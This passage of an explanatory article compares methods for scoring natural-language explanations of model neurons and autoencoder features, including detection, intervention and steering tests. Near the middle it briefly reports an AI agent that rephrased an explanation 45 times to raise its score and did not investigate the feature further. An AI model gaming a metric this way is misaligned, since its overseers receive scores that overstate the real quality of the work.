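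The figure of 82 percent may not apply to machine-written explanations. The human-written ones averaged three words, and the most common were nearly all about singular and plural forms, so the features they describe are probably not a typical sample. McCann expects machine-written explanations to overlap more but did not test this. Explainers often write longer sentences, which would make identical wording less common, but two differently worded explanations could still fit the same text.

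### Predicting activity does not show what a feature does

Detection tests whether an explanation predicts when a feature is active. Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour also needs to know what the feature's activity causes. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons against both the neurons' activity and its causal effects.

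The prediction test covered 300 neurons whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8. Precision, measured on sentences that GPT-3.5 wrote to fit each explanation, was 0.64. Recall, measured on real text, was 0.50, giving an F1 of 0.56. Even these top-scoring explanations were often wrong. For example, a neuron with the explanation "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday".

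The causal test swaps neuron values between two runs of the model. For example, the model completes the prompt "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The test replaces the values of some neurons in that run with their values from a run on "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons encode the year, the answer should change to 2001. The score is the share of swaps that change the output as expected.

The researchers applied this test to groups of neurons with explanations about numbers, verbs, times or places. In most tasks, choosing neurons by their explanations worked about as well as choosing them at random. Choosing them by explanations about numbers worked better than random choice, but far worse than choosing the neurons whose activations were most closely tied to the relevant words. In the first layer, the 20 percent of neurons with the strongest ties to those words accounted for 80 percent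 of the causal effect.

The explanations may have failed the causal test partly because they predicted activity badly, since activity was a useful guide to causal effects when the researchers measured it directly. An explanation with an excellent detection score might do better. The study doesn't show whether it would, because it tested neurons and simulation scores instead of autoencoder features and detection scores. No single neuron changed the model's behaviour in any of the tasks.

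Paulo and colleagues found a feature with a clear effect on the model's output but a low detection score. When they activated it in Gemma 2 9B, the model produced words associated with reputation, but the feature's detection score was only 0.6. The feature is naturally active where the model is likely to write about reputation next. Those contexts have no simple description, so a scorer would have to predict what Gemma was about to write to recognise them.

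For such features, Paulo and colleagues propose intervention scoring. They let the model continue a prompt normally, and then again with the feature's activation increased. A scorer reads both continuations, and the researchers calculate how likely it finds the explanation after each:

intervention score = average log p(explanation | changed text) − average log p(explanation | normal text).

Intervention scoring keeps the strength of the intervention fixed when comparing features, because a strong enough intervention on almost any feature can make the model produce repetitive text that is easy to describe. Features of trained autoencoders scored higher than random ones. Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so some features that looked uninterpretable from their contexts had effects that were easy to describe.

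An explanation can also score high on detection without describing the feature's effect on the model's output. In a LessWrong post about a project from autumn 2025, Parkhamchuk and Payne describe a Gemma 2 2B feature that helps predict words related to applications. An explanation of this role scored 0.55 on detection, while Delphi's description of the surrounding text scored 0.855. Delphi's description is better for predicting when the feature is active, but it leaves out what the feature helps the model write.

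### Careful human explanations can score lower

In tests by Paulo and colleagues, human explanations did about as well as Claude's on detection, with medians of 0.74 and 0.75. Human explanations did better on simulation, with a median of 0.36, compared with 0.30 for Claude's and 0.29 for Llama 70B's.

Parkhamchuk and Payne got a very different result. They compared three sources of explanations for 27 features of Gemma 2 2B:

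- Delphi, which wrote each explanation in one step from example contexts
- an agent, which could also test hypotheses on new text, change the feature's activation and revise its explanation
- interpretability researchers, who used Neuronpedia to do similar experiments by hand

Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the machine explanations and scored all three kinds.

| Source | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding score |
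|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Agent | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Delphi | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

The researchers wrote their explanations to be accurate, concise and clear about exceptions, and to mention any effects on the output. Parkhamchuk and Payne think these qualifications confused the scorer. The embedding scores fit this reading, because they measure only similarity of meaning and were nearly the same for all three sources.

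A low score can result from the scorer misapplying an explanation, and one example is hard to explain otherwise. Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 0.975, while a human explanation that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 0.59. If half the test contexts were positives, the scorer must have accepted at least 95 percent of them with Delphi's explanation. The human explanation fits the same contexts, and random negatives seldom contain the two extra phrases, so a scorer that applied it correctly should have done almost as well.

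In one run, the agent tried to raise its score by rephrasing an explanation 45 times. It gained 2 percent and did not investigate the feature any further. The agent also rarely tested how features affect the output, which the scores don't reward. A simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept the highest-scoring one did better than both Delphi and the agent.

Parkhamchuk and Payne see their results as weak evidence that the features limit how high any explanation can score. The results for the human-written explanations are poor evidence for this because the scorer may have misapplied those explanations, the sample is small, and the researchers were not writing for the scorer. The study does show that a higher detection score doesn't always mean a better explanation for a human reader.

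### Do higher scores make features more useful for steering?

Steering means adding a feature's direction to a model's activations while it writes, to push the text towards a concept. If x is the model's activations, d the feature's direction, m a scale such as the feature's highest activation, and α the chosen strength, then steering replaces x with

x + α × m × d.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether autoencoders with higher detection-style scores are better for steering. They trained 90 autoencoders on three language models, using five architectures and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with SAEBench's 14-context test. To measure steering, they had a language model rate whether the steered text contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent.

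When autoencoders were ranked by interpretability score and by how well they worked for steering, the two rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.30, with a 95 percent range of 0.16 to 0.42. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.30 means that the autoencoder with the higher interpretability score was also better for steering in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance.

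The relationship depended on sparsity. With about 50 active features per token, τ was 0.54, and with about 520 it was −0.22. With only 15 autoencoders, a value as far from zero as −0.22 could easily arise by chance.

The relationship disappeared (τ was about zero) when Wang and colleagues selected features that are especially good for steering. They amplified each feature and chose those that caused large changes in the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. A researcher who wants to steer a model should therefore test the effects of candidate features directly. The study compares whole autoencoders, so it doesn't show how well an individual explanation's score predicts that feature's usefulness.

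### Finding the cause of a low score

A low score can have several causes, each needing a different response. The most useful way to find the cause is to change one part of the test and see whether the score rises.

| Possible cause | What to change |
|---|---|
| Bad explanation | Write a new explanation from different contexts |
| Weak scorer | Give the same explanation and contexts to another scorer or a person |
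| Pattern longer than the context | Give both the explainer and the scorer more text |
| No simple pattern | Test the feature without an explanation |

A bad explanation can miss a simple pattern. In a random model studied by Heap and colleagues, one feature responds to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and the name of a lighting company. The explainer described the feature as responding to nouns for people or things with authority over something. A person who read the examples could correct this at once. If the new explanation scores well on new contexts, the problem was the old explanation.

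A weak scorer can misclassify contexts even when the explanation is correct. Spelling is a likely cause of such errors, because language models read tokens instead of letters. Parkhamchuk and Payne found a feature for tokens ending in "u" that Delphi had described as "short substrings". A scorer might overlook such tokens even with the right explanation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* avoided this problem by using a simple program to check explanations about spelling.

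**A pattern longer than the context** can mislead both the explainer and the scorer. For the feature that fires on doctors' names, an explainer that can't see the word "doctor" may write only "names of people". Giving the scorer more text won't correct that explanation, so the explainer needs more text too. The researcher must also relabel the longer contexts, because a former negative may now include an active token. Paulo and colleagues found that modest changes in context length made little difference to typical scores, so short contexts are probably not the main cause of low scores overall, though they could be for particular features.

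**The lack of a simple pattern** is the hardest cause of a low score to establish, because someone might still find a better explanation. Parkhamchuk and Payne grouped their 27 features by how much of each feature's activation fell on its most common token. The best explanation averaged 0.92 over detection, fuzzing and embedding scores where that share was at least half, and 0.77 where it was under a tenth. Each of these two groups had only five features, but the difference suggests that activation spread across many tokens is harder to explain.

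Paulo and Belrose's odd-one-out test can help here because it doesn't use an explanation of the feature. If a judge can reliably pick out the context that doesn't activate the feature, the other contexts share a recognisable pattern, and a better explanation may be possible. If the judge fails, there may be no pattern, or it may be too subtle for the judge or, as with the "reputation" feature, easier to see in what the model writes next.
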